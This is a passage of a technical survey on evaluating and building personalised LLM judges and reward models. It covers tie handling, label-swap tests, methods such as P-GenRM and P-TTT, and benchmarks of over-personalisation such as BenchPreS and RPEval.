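Zhou and Li tested 24 combinations of model and scoring method on RMGAP, where one of four answers suits each request. The models ranged from 7 to 685 billion parameters, but none was among the strongest of late 2026. These are some of the results, in percent.

| Model | How it scores | Accuracy | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Trained reward model | 69.97 | 49.16 | 57.95 |
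| Qwen3-235B | Ranks all four answers at once | 69.77 | 49.27 | 16.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ranks all four answers at once | 67.83 | 46.75 | 10.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Probability of "YES" when asked if the answer is good | 66.81 | 43.82 | 34.58 |
| Qwen3-235B | Whole number from 1 to 10 | 58.08 | 34.61 | 40.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Whole number from 1 to 10 | 52.51 | 29.15 | 42.26 |

The highest accuracy was 69.97% and the highest best-of-four score was 49.27%, while a fixed ranking would score 50% and 25%. Any two answers in an RMGAP item form a reversal pair, because each is the preferred answer to a different request. The formula for R − W therefore applies, and the Skywork model must have ranked between 40% and 70% of these pairs correctly in both contexts.

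Best-of-four accuracy is lower because one mistake in three comparisons is enough to fail. If the Skywork model's mistakes were independent, 70% accuracy on each comparison would give a best-of-four accuracy of 0.7³, or about 34%. The actual figure is 49%, which means its mistakes are concentrated in some of the requests. The best-of-four test is also closer to practice, since developers often have a model write several answers and use a reward model to pick one.

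RM-Mistral-7B, another trained reward model, scored 50.01% and 25.15%, almost exactly what a fixed ranking would give. But a fixed ranking would also be perfectly consistent under paraphrase, and no model's consistency exceeded 60.4%. RM-Mistral-7B must therefore change its ranking when the wording changes, in ways unrelated to the style the user wants.

The judges that ranked all four answers at once were accurate but very inconsistent. Zhou and Li attribute the inconsistency to the difficulty of producing one of 24 orders in a single step. Two features of the test may exaggerate it. The program shuffled the four answers before showing them, and if it reshuffled them for each wording, some of the inconsistency comes from position rather than the paraphrase. The measure also requires all four places to match across wordings, but a request determines only which answer should come first. A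 judge can put the museum sentence first every time and still fail because it sometimes ranks the podcast script last and sometimes the exam answer.

### Ties and scores below chance

Three judges scored well below 50% on RMGAP: Qwen3-8B (45.0%), Qwen2.5-7B (43.8%) and Llama-3.1-8B (30.0%). If there were no ties, Llama-3.1-8B's score would mean that R − W is −40 points. It would then have read the requests backwards in at least 40% of pairs, which is hard to believe.

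Ties are a much better explanation. Zhou and Li count a comparison as correct only if the right answer's score is strictly higher, so a tie counts as wrong. All three judges gave whole-number scores from 1 to 10, and if the program couldn't find a number in the reply after three attempts, it recorded a 5. If a judge ties on a share t of comparisons and is right on a share a of the rest, its reported accuracy is

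(1 − t) × a.

Llama-3.1-8B would score 30% if it tied 40% of the time and guessed on the rest. If it did better than chance on the rest, it must have tied more often. None of the 19 judges that used other methods scored below 50%. The same two Qwen models scored about 67% when the researchers rated each answer by the probability of "YES". That method also rates one answer at a time, but it can separate two answers that would both get an 8.

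Zhou and Li don't report how often the judges tied, so the explanation rests partly on other tests. In *IdeaReward* (2026), which compares research ideas, judges limited to whole numbers often gave both ideas the same score in more than 40% to 60% of pairs, and reward models with decimal scores tied far less. A wider scale may not be enough to prevent ties. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a GPT-5 judge that scored answers from 0 to 100. The researchers took pairs that it had scored equally, although one answer was better, and asked it to compare the two directly. It chose one in 97.9% of cases and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could usually identify the better answer in pairs it had scored as ties.

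Ties may also have raised the consistency of the judges that give whole-number scores, because a judge that gives every answer an 8 produces the same ranking however the user words the request. A researcher should report the tie rate and give half a point for each tie, so that a judge that can't distinguish the answers scores 50%. Averaging the scores from several runs reduces ties, as *J1* found for models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

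### Reversing a user's past choices

RPR and RMGAP provide context as a description. When the context is an interaction history instead, a judge has to infer the preference from which answers the person picked, but it can appear to do so while ignoring the picks. *Using Context Is Not Enough* tests for this by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the history while leaving the questions and answers unchanged.

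The researchers trained reward models from two very small language models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. For each prediction, the reward models received four of the user's past comparisons. The users were simulated, and in one dataset, one user always preferred the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one. After the swap, only 14.05% of the initially correct predictions changed, on average across three datasets and both models.

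Reversing all the labels doesn't always describe a person with the opposite preference. Suppose a dataset has only two users, one who likes jokes and one who likes rigour. They disagree on two of the four past comparisons, and in the other two they both reject an answer full of spelling mistakes. Reversing all four labels would describe someone who likes spelling mistakes, which neither user does. Reversing only the two on which they disagree turns the joke-lover's history into the rigour-lover's.

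The researchers therefore checked every altered history against the full list of simulated users. They first confirmed that the original history pointed clearly to one answer. They then kept an altered history only if at least one user could have produced it and every such user preferred the other answer. An item's flip rate was the share of its valid alterations that changed the prediction, and each item counted equally in the average. Checking against the full list makes the right answer certain, but it works only when the researcher knows every possible user. With real people, someone would have to judge what the altered history implies.

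Despite the low flip rate, the models had evidently learned something from the histories, but it didn't carry over to new items. On the training data, adding the past comparisons raised accuracy in one dataset from 48% to 97% for the smaller model and from 50% to nearly 100% for the larger. On new items, the gains were only 2 to 6 points across all the datasets, and the smaller model reached 53% in that same dataset. The researchers suggest that the models relied on cues such as which questions the user had asked. Four particular questions could be almost enough to identify a training item, so a model could memorise the right answer for each set of questions. For example, it could learn that the joke is correct after questions about gravity and rust, without learning to check whether the user had picked the funny explanations.

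Accuracy on new items was so low that many of the "initially correct" predictions were probably lucky guesses. In the dataset with two users, the smaller model was right 53.3% of the time and had a flip rate of 6.8%, so it got both versions right in about 4% of cases. Including an instruction to pay attention to the labels in both training and testing didn't reliably help. It raised the flip rate from 6.8% to 9.0% in that dataset but lowered it from 20.8% to 8.2% in another.

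Much larger models may do better. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) gave models examples with the wrong labels, such as positive reviews marked negative. Small models kept answering according to the usual meaning, while large ones could adopt the reversed labels. According to *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models still can't adopt them. The user-history test should be easier in one respect, because a user who prefers the derivation doesn't contradict the meaning of any word. But size alone may not be enough. *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* found that general language models struggled to infer preferences from past feedback without further training, and that models with only 7 to 8 billion parameters did better after such training.

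Substituting another person's history, as the PersonaJudge study did, tests whether a judge uses information specific to the user. In *APeB* (2026), three models did hardly better with a stranger's history than with none, and clearly better with the user's own, so their gains came from information about that user. A judge that uses only the topics someone asks about could pass this check, because a stranger asks about other things, but it would fail the label swap, which keeps the topics and reverses the choices.

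### Diagnosing three judges

Here are invented results for three judges on the same reversal pairs. Ties count as wrong, and the two answers appear in the same order in both contexts.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without context | 50% | 50% | 15% |
| Accuracy with context | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| Right in both contexts | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Wrong in both contexts | 0% | 0% | 50% |
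| Flip rate | 67% | 67% | 89% |
| Ties with context | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Choices that change with the order | 2% | 50% | Scores answers separately |

Judge A follows the context in half the pairs and prefers the same answer regardless of context in the other half. The order in which the answers appear makes almost no difference, so the judge is favouring the answer itself, not its position. The researcher should look at the pairs it fails. If one answer in them is much longer or more polished, the judge is giving the context too little weight relative to general quality, and repeating the runs won't fix that.

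Judge B has the same scores as Judge A until the researcher swaps the order of the two responses in each pair. Judge B then chooses a different response in half the pairs, so in those pairs it was choosing by position. If the researcher runs it in both orders and discards the pairs with conflicting verdicts, half the pairs remain, and Judge B is almost always right on them. Its verdicts on the discarded pairs are unusable.

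Judge C looks the worst because it ties on half the comparisons, and counting those ties as errors puts its accuracy at 45%, below chance. It is right on 90% of the comparisons it decides (45 out of 50), and its correct choices usually reverse when the context does. Counting each tie as half a point raises its accuracy to 70%. Before rejecting Judge C, the researcher should have it compare the tied answers directly.

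## Building judges that use the person and the context

Pitis and colleagues separate judging into two steps, inferring the context and then comparing the answers given that context. Once a test has shown which step a judge gets wrong, a developer can try to build a better judge by improving that step.

### Splitting the error in two

A short prompt usually fits several contexts. Let p(z) be the true probability of context z, and let Δ(z) be the joke's lead over the derivation in that context. The overall lead is an average that gives more weight to likelier contexts:

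Δ = Σ p(z) Δ(z).

A judge has its own estimates of the probabilities and the leads, which a hat marks below. Pitis and colleagues prove an upper bound on its error in the overall lead:

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z) |Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)| + Σ |Δ̂(z)| |p(z) − p̂(z)|.

The first sum is the judging error, which is how far off the judge's leads are, averaged over the true contexts. The second is the inference error, which is how far off its probabilities are. A wrong probability adds more to the inference error in a context where the judge gives one answer a large lead.

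Suppose that "Why is the sky blue?" comes from a party planner with probability 0.7 and from an exam candidate with probability 0.3. The joke scores 2 points higher than the derivation for the party planner and 3 points lower for the exam candidate, so its overall lead is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5. A judge that has both score differences right but estimates the probabilities as 0.4 and 0.6 calculates an overall lead of 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.0 and picks the derivation. Its judging error is zero, and its inference error of 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.5 accounts for the whole difference between the two leads.

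Another judge might have the right probabilities but estimate that the joke trails by only 1 in the exam. It would then calculate an overall lead of 1.1 for the joke and still pick it. The error of 0.6 in that lead comes entirely from judging.

The actual error can be much smaller than the bound. If the joke led by 2 at the party and by 3 in the exam, the wrong probabilities would change the overall lead only from 2.3 to 2.6, although the bound would still be 1.5. A wrong guess about the context therefore does the most harm when the contexts favour different answers. Two errors can also partly cancel. A judge with both the wrong probabilities and the wrong exam lead gets 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, which is closer to the true lead than either judge above. It picks the joke by luck, so a developer should test the two steps separately.

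How much error each step contributes depends on how specific the context is. With no context, there is nothing to infer, and all the ambiguity is left to the judging step. If the context were "the preferred response is the joke", judging would be trivial, but inferring the context would be as hard as answering the original question. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes. Their judges became less accurate from criteria to scenarios to profiles, which fits the conjecture. Pitis and colleagues also suggest that annotators might spend their time better describing contexts than ranking answers to vague prompts, because a prompt probably has fewer plausible contexts than possible answers.

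### Training on reversal pairs

To improve the judging step, Pitis and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter reward model, based on Mistral, to take the context into account. They used 10,167 comparisons with criteria and 10,167 with scenarios from RPR's training set. They added 13,333 ordinary comparisons from UltraFeedback with generic contexts such as "Overall quality" or "No context provided", presumably so that the model would still recognise a good answer when the context provides little information. Training took about eight hours on one A100 graphics processor.

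This model's high scores on RPR's own test items may partly reflect GPT-4 Turbo's tendencies, so results on other datasets are more informative. The table gives percentage accuracy with context before and after the training.

| Test set | Source of the context | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multifaceted Bench | Different instructions to the assistant for the same request | 67.9 | 78.7 |
| HHH | A description of honesty, helpfulness or harmlessness | 90.5 | 91.9 |
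| RewardBench | A standard for each type of task | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Chatbot Arena | A criterion that GPT-4 guessed from the prompt and answers | 79.3 | 78.1 |
| Chatbot Arena | A criterion that GPT-4 wrote after seeing the user's vote | 85.9 | 90.9 |

The two Chatbot Arena rows show why it matters to infer the criterion well, since even a judge that uses context well gains little from a poor guess. Without any context, the trained model was right 77.2% of the time. A guessed criterion added only 0.9 points, while a criterion based on the user's vote added 13.7. Some of that larger gain is artificial, because a model that knows the winner can write a criterion that simply describes the winning answer.

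The reversals seem to matter more than the mere presence of criteria. The researchers also trained the same model on 40,000 examples from the Preference Collection, the training set for Preference Bench. These examples include criteria, but the better answer is usually clear without them. This training lowered accuracy on Multifaceted Bench from 67.9% to 64.1%, whereas the mix with RPR, which has about 34,000 examples, raised it to 78.7%.

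Training on reasonable reversals also made the model better at following an unreasonable request to prefer bad answers. On Preference Bench, when told to prefer poor answers, the model picked the better answer 29.3% of the time, down from 50.5% before the training. If it had exactly reversed its usual ranking, it would have picked the better answer about 9% of the time. A two-billion-parameter model also improved, from 65.5% to 90.9% on RPR's scenarios and from 59.7% to 68.1% on Multifaceted Bench.

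### Inferring a description of the user

When the user hasn't stated a context, the judge needs evidence about what they want. Pitis and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo some of a synthetic user's past choices. It grouped the choices by what they had in common, drafted a profile, criticised the draft and revised it. The trained reward model then used the profile to judge new pairs.

| Information about the user | Mean agreement with the user's labels |
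|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| Profile from 2 choices | 63.7% |
| Profile from 8 choices | 69.6% |
| Profile from 32 choices | 76.2% |
| True profile | 80.3% |

On average, two choices gave about 40% of the gain from the true profile, and 32 gave about 85%, but results varied widely among the five users. For one user whose tastes conflicted with the model's defaults, two choices raised agreement from 31% to 56%. For another, 32 choices raised it only from 53% to 61%, and even the true profile raised it only to 67%.

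Real people will probably be harder to describe. The researchers made the "true" profiles by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same instructions and 20 comparisons with randomly chosen winners. They discarded profiles that GPT-4 Turbo applied inconsistently when the order of the answers changed, and kept five that differed clearly from one another. Each user therefore had tastes that GPT-4 Turbo could describe in a paragraph and then apply. In addition, most users in PersonalRewardBench have made fewer than 32 choices.

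With so few choices, a model can easily invent a wrong explanation for them. Someone who picks the paint joke may like jokes or just short answers. SynthesizeMe, a method from Ryan and colleagues, therefore checks its explanations against choices it has held back. Given a past comparison, a language model explains which answer the user might prefer and why, then predicts the user's choice. The method discards explanations that led to a wrong prediction. It does this for ten random subsets of the user's choices, keeps the set of explanations that best predicts the held-back choices, and has the model write a persona from that set. It then runs ten more trials with the persona to select the most useful past comparisons. The final prompt contains the persona and those comparisons.

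The check is weak when the user has made few choices. Suppose the method holds back three comparisons and all ten sets of explanations are worthless, so their predictions are no better than independent coin tosses. The chance that at least one set predicts all three comparisons correctly is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or about 74%.

The persona also contributed less than one might expect. These accuracies are percentages on Chatbot Arena items, with a margin of error of about four points.

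| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Persona | 59.2 | 53.7 |
| Past comparisons | 55.1 | 62.0 |
| Both | 61.6 | 62.0 |

The larger model's gain came entirely from the past comparisons, but the persona did help the smaller model, which wrote its personas using instructions refined with the larger one. To check whether personas describe the right person, Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare them with what PRISM participants had said they wanted from an AI. It rated 56% of the larger model's personas as a strong match for the right participant's statement, and 46% to 47% as a strong match for a random participant's. Many of the personas must be so general that they fit almost anyone.

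With the larger model, accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 points for each additional past comparison, over a range of 2 to 15. The prompts also worked when one model wrote them and another used them, so a developer could pay for a strong model once to write the prompt and then run a cheaper one. But adding the prompts to a reward model that had already learned the crowd's preferences made no reliable difference.

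### Writing criteria for each request

A persona stays the same whatever the user asks. It might describe the mother with the class cards and the exam tutoring as someone who values humour and precision, which doesn't settle whether the next answer she gets should contain a joke or a formula. Seo and Lee (2026) address this in *P-CHECK* by training a small model to write a new checklist for each request. The model receives the current request and a summary of the user's history, and lists what this user would want from the answer. An LLM judge then scores each answer from 1 to 10 on every item, and the final score is a weighted sum of the item scores.

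To decide whether checklists were worth pursuing, Seo and Lee ran two experiments with 100 users from PersonalRewardBench and found that judges could apply personal criteria much better than they could identify them. In one experiment, four language models read a user's history and a request, then chose between a checklist that justified the user's actual choice and one that justified the opposite. They were right 50–53% of the time, hardly better than guessing. In the other, the judges received a correct checklist based on different answers to the same request, and their accuracy rose from 52–57% to 81–87%. A persona based on the user's labelled choices raised it only to 66–69%.

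To create training data, GPT-4o-mini wrote checklists that the user's chosen answer met and the rejected one failed. Such lists tend to include items that any good answer would meet. To find the personal items, the researchers looked for three users with very different tastes and had a model write answers for them. They then measured how much each item helps to separate the chosen answer from the rejected one and the answers for other users:

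importance = N′ / P′ − N / P.

P is the chosen answer's total score on the checklist, N is the average total of the other answers, and the primes mark these totals with the item removed. Suppose a joke that the mother chose for a card scores 9 for humor and 8 for clarity, while the other answers average 2 and 8. Then N/P is 10/17, or 0.59. Without the item about humor, the ratio rises to 8/8, or 1, so that item's importance is 0.41. Without the item about clarity, the ratio falls to 2/9, so that item's importance is negative, and the method counts it as zero. The checklist model learns to label its items essential, important or optional according to these values.

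With Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters as judges, average accuracy across three test sets rose from 53.2% to 63.6%. The larger judge improved from 52.8% to 65.1% on PRISM. It also improved from 53.6% to 61.6% on Chatbot Arena, although the checklist model had trained only on PRISM users. On PRISM, accuracy fell to 60.0% when the researchers removed the importance weights. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote ten candidate answers for each request in the third test set, BESPOKE, using P-Check's rewards to choose among them raised the average quality score from 51.6 to 59.8.

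However, P-Check scored 65.1% on PRISM, while the reward model of the same size that Ryan and colleagues trained on the crowd's votes scored 64.3%. This difference is too small to establish that P-Check captures individual taste. Seo and Lee also acknowledge that some preferences, such as tone or pacing, are hard to state as checklist items, and that a wrong item directly distorts the score.

P-GenRM, from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, puts the inference and the judging into a single model. For each request, the model reads three of the user's past comparisons, writes a persona for that situation, derives weighted criteria and scores the answers. Training starts with examples written by OpenAI's o3. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for two things:

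reward = 0.5 × coverage + 1.0 × correctness.

Correctness is 1 if the user's chosen answer gets the higher score and 0 if not. Coverage, which an LLM judge rates from 0 to 1, measures how well the analysis reflects preferences the user has stated but the model wasn't given. A final stage adds more difficult comparisons. Reinforcement learning contributed the most after the initial examples, raising accuracy from 66.8% to 71.1% on Chatbot Arena and from 57.1% to 63.8% on PRISM.

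The finished 8-billion-parameter P-GenRM model scored 72.7% on Chatbot Arena and 65.3% on the other dataset, compared with 67.2% and 63.3% for a reward model trained on everyone's votes. Each difference is about two standard errors or slightly more, so the evidence of personalisation is better for P-GenRM than for P-Check. Accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 59.8% with one past comparison to 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three, then levelled off at 72.5% with four.

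Zhang and colleagues then improve the score by spending more computation on each judgment. The model writes several analyses of the user and averages their scores. It also scores the answers using the preferences of similar users, and adds that average:

final score = average over m analyses of the user + average over n similar users.

With 16 analyses and 8 similar users, accuracy rose to 75.9% on Chatbot Arena and 68.1% on PRISM. But 32 analyses of the user alone gave 75.6% and 67.7%, so adding similar users mainly saved computation. With 16 analyses and 16 similar users, the gain disappeared. Similar users alone gave only 66.9% and 57.7%. The formula gives the similar users as a group the same weight as the user, however many there are, so the group's preferences could override those of a user whose taste is unusual for that group.

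*SenseJudge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no training. It sorts requests into eight categories, such as mathematics and creative writing, and takes ten labelled comparisons from each. For each comparison, DeepSeek-R1 writes a statement of why the person might have preferred the chosen answer. The judge then applies every statement to all ten comparisons. A program tries every combination of statements and keeps the one whose majority vote best matches the person's choices. The judge evaluates new answers in that category by majority vote over the selected statements.

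Overall accuracy rose from 66.9% to 72.8% for Qwen3-14B and from 60.3% to 67.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's judgments also depended less on the order of the answers, with the same answer winning in both orders 68% of the time, up from 60%. The evidence comes from only three annotators, who each labelled the same 1,000 comparisons. Ten statements allow 1,023 combinations, so the combination that best matches the same ten comparisons may do so partly by luck.

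Personalization may not explain all of the gain either, since voting and clearer standards can help any judge. On RewardBench, which uses one standard for everyone, the method scored 90.6% with a 72-billion-parameter judge and beat the general LLM judges in the comparison. Applying one annotator's statements to another annotator's choices would show how much of the gain depends on the individual.

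### Writing past choices into the weights

A judge can also read the user's past comparisons instead of a written description. The small reward models in *Using Context Is Not Enough* did this but mostly ignored which answers the user had picked. The same paper proposes preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT). This method uses each choice to adjust some of the model's weights, which normally stay fixed after training.

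For each past comparison, the method runs both answers through the model and records the internal activations at the end of each one. These are lists of numbers, k⁺ for the chosen answer and k⁻ for the rejected one. It then updates a weight matrix W:

W_new = W_old + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ.

Here η sets the step size, and v is a direction that the method derives from the part of the model that produces the score. The T turns a column of numbers into a row, so the product is a matrix. When the model later scores a new answer, the update raises the score if the answer's activations are more like the chosen answer's than the rejected one's, and lowers it if they are more like the rejected one's.

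Suppose there are only two activations, one for humour and one for equations. A joke is (1, 0) and a derivation is (0, 1), so choosing a joke over a derivation gives k⁺ − k⁻ = (1, −1). If the step changes the score by 0.5 for each unit of similarity, a new joke gains 0.5 and a new derivation loses 0.5. Each such choice therefore adds 1 to the joke's lead, and four choices add 4. If the user had picked the derivation all four times, the joke's lead would shrink by 4. The paper proves this symmetry for a model with one adjustable layer. The prediction flips only if the change is larger than the lead the model gives one answer by default.

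In the label-swap test, P-TTT had an average flip rate of 77.8%, compared with 14.05% for models that read the comparisons as text. P-TTT also predicted new choices better. These are the accuracies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model, in percent, using four past comparisons.

| Simulated users | Comparisons as text | P-TTT |
|---|---|---|
| Two types (UF-P-2) | 53.3 | 75.4 |
| Four types (UF-P-4) | 60.5 | 64.0 |
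| 120 users (PersonalLLM) | 51.1 | 61.3 |

Scoring was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as when the comparisons were in the prompt, because the model no longer had to process them with each new answer. It was 6 to 10 times as fast as conventional fine-tuning for each user.

All of these users were simulated, and their choices followed fixed rules. Real choices contain errors, and because P-TTT responds to reversed labels, a mistaken choice pushes its score in the wrong direction. If one choice in five is wrong, as the retest figures suggested under the simplest assumptions, the chance that all four past choices are right is 0.8⁴, or 41%.

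### Comparing the methods

| Method | Past choices per user | Work for each judgment | What a person can read | One user's changing tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware reward model | None if the user states the context, otherwise 2 to 32 in the tests | One score per answer | The context or profile | Follows a new context if it receives one |
| SynthesizeMe | At least 5 in the tests | One judgment with a long prompt | A persona and past comparisons | Same persona for every request |
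| P-Check | A summary of the available history | Write a checklist, then score each item | The checklist and its weights | New checklist for each request |
| P-GenRM | 3 | Write an analysis, or up to 24 for the best results | A persona and weighted criteria | New criteria for each request |
| SenseJudge | 10 per category | One judgment per statement, up to 10 | The statements | Separate statements for each category |
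| P-TTT | 4 | One score per answer after a quick update | Nothing | Same adjusted weights for every request |

Running times differ less than the table might suggest. On eight graphics processors, P-GenRM took about 14 minutes to judge the Chatbot Arena test set with one analysis per judgment, and 23 minutes with 16 analyses and 8 similar users. A 70-billion-parameter model that followed the same procedure without the special training took 39 minutes and was less accurate. Preparation also matters, because P-Check and P-GenRM need a large collection of other people's choices for training, whereas SenseJudge needs only the user's own.

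Readable criteria let a user or developer find mistakes. Zhang and colleagues print an analysis that P-GenRM produced for one PRISM participant and a question about moral responsibility. According to the analysis, the participant's weight on values rises to 30 for ethical topics, but the criteria that follow give values a weight of 5. A reader can spot this contradiction and correct the number, but nobody could find a similar mistake by looking at P-TTT's weights.

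The same two analyses suggest that new criteria for each request don't always differ much. Helpfulness has a weight of 30 in both, and factuality changes only from 20 to 25. The main addition for the moral question is an item for philosophical engagement, with a weight of 15. These adjustments are reasonable but much smaller than the change from wanting a joke to wanting a derivation.

P-TTT could have particular trouble with the mother's two purposes. Suppose she has chosen two jokes for class cards and two derivations for exam notes. In the two-number example, the updates cancel exactly, and the model learns nothing about her. Real activations also reflect the prompt, so a trained model might distinguish the two purposes. The tests with simulated users didn't examine this because each user's rule was the same for every request. In the single-layer analysis, the updates are added together,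 so an old choice counts as much as a recent one.

The studies of SynthesizeMe, P-Check, P-GenRM and SenseJudge used choices by real people, so their gains don't depend on simulated tastes. But they measured accuracy on ordinary comparisons, not on cases where the same person wants opposite things. Zhang and colleagues compare criteria written for each request with SynthesizeMe's fixed persona, using o3 as the judge. The criteria raised accuracy from 67.7% to 69.1% on Chatbot Arena and from 58.5% to 63.9% on PRISM. The first gain is within the margin of error. The second may come partly from extra information, since the instructions for writing the criteria also include the user's stated preferences from PRISM's survey.

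A direct test would give the judge the mother's history and both of her requests, the class card and the exam notes. Repeating each comparison with the correct criterion supplied would show whether the judge has trouble inferring the criterion or applying it. If the judge passes with the criterion but fails with only the history, the developer should improve the inference or have the assistant ask the mother what the answer is for.

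## Checking when a preference should apply and whether users gain

Suppose the mother's assistant has stored that she likes jokes, and she asks it to write to the exam board requesting extra time for the boy she tutors. That letter shouldn't contain a joke. Using information about a user where it doesn't help or doesn't belong is called over-personalisation, and a model can do this and still score well on tests of following preferences. Even when a preference does apply, following it may not make the user like the answer more, so this needs its own check, as does over-personalisation.

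### Right use and wrong use

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, tested whether models leave out unsuitable preferences when writing formal messages to other people. They combined ten invented users with 39 tasks, such as applying to a bank for a loan or asking a court clerk for an accommodation at a hearing. Each user's stored memory held about 152 facts, including five preferences about how the assistant should write. They measured two rates:

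right-use rate = suitable preferences used / all suitable preferences

wrong-use rate = unsuitable preferences used / all unsuitable preferences.

Suppose a user needs a letter for a loan application and has stored preferences for bold text, a humorous tone, a comedian's perspective, the format of a school newsletter and the nickname "Rambo". Only the bold text suits the letter. A model that always applies every preference uses the one suitable preference, so its right-use rate is 100% and it looks perfect on a test that measures only how well models follow preferences. But it also uses all four unsuitable preferences, so its wrong-use rate is 100% too. A model that never applies preferences scores 0% on both. As with *PairPref*'s selectivity score, subtracting the wrong-use rate from the right-use rate gives zero for both models.

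On average, 1.7 of the five preferences suited a message. The table shows the results for four of the ten models, in percent. The last column is the wrong-use rate when the prompt also had an instruction to include only suitable preferences.

| Model | Right use | Wrong use | Difference | Wrong use with the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.3 | 41.0 | 46.4 | 21.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.9 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 14.0 |
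| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6 | 61.2 | 26.5 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.7 | 86.5 | 2.2 | 12.8 |

Even GPT-5.2, which had the largest difference, put about 1.5 suitable preferences and 1.4 unsuitable ones into each message. Mistral 7B had the lowest wrong-use rate, at 38.5%, but only because it used few preferences of any kind. Its right-use rate was 49.8%. All ten models could list every stored preference when asked, so forgetting doesn't explain the low rates.

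Yoon and colleagues conclude that models treat preferences as rules that always apply. They also conclude that models which follow suitable preferences more also misuse unsuitable ones more, but this is too strong. Six of the models had right-use rates between 86% and 89%, but wrong-use rates from 41% to 86%. The standard prompt also encouraged misuse, because it included the instruction that the memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed". With the added instruction, Gemini 3 Pro's wrong-use rate fell by 74 points and its right-use rate by only 4. It could evidently recognise most of the unsuitable preferences, but didn't leave them out unless instructed to.

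Three of the researchers labelled whether each preference was suitable and kept only the cases they all agreed on. The labels are therefore fairly reliable, but the test provides little evidence about informal messages, where a joke might or might not be welcome.

### Everyday requests

In everyday requests, a preference can be unsuitable for practical rather than social reasons. *PairPref* tests newer models on such cases. The models chose the right reply for both situations in a pair fairly often, but rarely wrote suitable answers for both. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 57.9% of pairs when choosing and 17.9% when writing, while Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.4% and 9.3%. Across eight models, 71% to 92% of the written pairs used the preference in both situations.

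In one example, a user prefers hand-poured coffee but can afford only the self-serve urn. When Claude Opus 5 was given replies to choose from, it picked the one recommending the urn. When it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later. Setting a preference aside may be easier when one of the available replies already does so.

The exact success rates depend on the scoring. The researchers excluded answers that covered both possibilities, such as recommending one drink if the user is alone and another in company, though some users would be happy with such an answer. An LLM judge decided whether each written answer used the preference, and it counted implicit use.

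A stricter prompt raised GPT-6 Astra's success in writing from 17.9% to 26.8%. Filtering memories by topic would hardly help, because the preference matches the topic in both situations in a pair. A program that checked whether the stored preference was relevant to the request marked it relevant in both situations for 98.6% of pairs.

Better storage doesn't solve the problem either. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four memory systems in *Why Bother Me Again?*, using four simulated users with preferences about how an assistant should work with them, such as when to ask for confirmation. The systems that retrieve stored notes did no better than no memory at all. A system that keeps its notes in files was more accurate, but it applied preferences in contexts where they didn't belong.

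### How an irrelevant preference affects the wording

A preference can also be relevant without deciding the whole answer. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an assistant can treat a preference: ignore it, accommodate it alongside general suggestions, or let it dominate the answer. For example, someone who likes music with a strong rhythm probably wants the assistant to ignore that preference when they ask for music to help them sleep.

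Their benchmark, RPEval, tests whether models can tell which use of a preference is right for a given question. People were right 95% of the time, compared with 66% for DeepSeek-V3, 53% for GPT-4.1 and 51% for GPT-5. The gap was widest where the right choice was to ignore the preference. People got 86% of those cases right and the models 6% to 38%, although the prompt included a reminder to check whether the preference was relevant. When a question came with several preferences, people judged all of them correctly 73% of the time, and no model did so more than 6% of the time.

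Feng and colleagues report that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences that don't apply. This holds for the models' written answers. With the reminder, Qwen2.5-7B handled 38% of the "ignore" cases correctly and GPT-5 only 8%. But when the models only had to name the right way to use a preference, Qwen2.5-7B did worst, at 6%.

The researchers examined one case to see how an irrelevant preference gets into an answer. The user had a stored preference for a lively home and often organising small reunions, and asked for Valentine's Day gifts for a moody cat. A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability, so the researchers compared these probabilities with and without the preference in the prompt. Words such as "reunion" and "lively" had almost no chance of appearing without the preference and a much higher chance with it, so the suggestions shifted towards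 a party. The researchers call this tendency to reuse words and styles from the prompt "attraction bias".

The example convincingly describes what went wrong, but it is a single case with hand-picked words, and a relevant preference should also make related words more likely. To show that models fail to distinguish relevant preferences from irrelevant ones, the researchers would need to compare how strongly each kind affects word choice across many questions. *OP-Bench* (2026) offers some broader support, reporting that models give more attention to retrieved memories than to the user's question, even after adjusting for length. Attention is the weight a model gives to each part of its input as it writes, and a high weight doesn't prove that the memory caused the mistake.

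Feng and colleagues address this by having the model consider what the user would have typed. For example, someone who wanted ideas for a cat's party would probably have mentioned the guests. For each possible use of the preference, the model judges how plausible that aim is for this user and how closely the real question matches what a user with that aim would have asked. It ranks the uses on both measures and picks the one with the best combined rank. This raised accuracy on single preferences from 51% to 77% for GPT-4.1 and from 52% to 76% for GPT-5.

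### Asking the people whose memories they are

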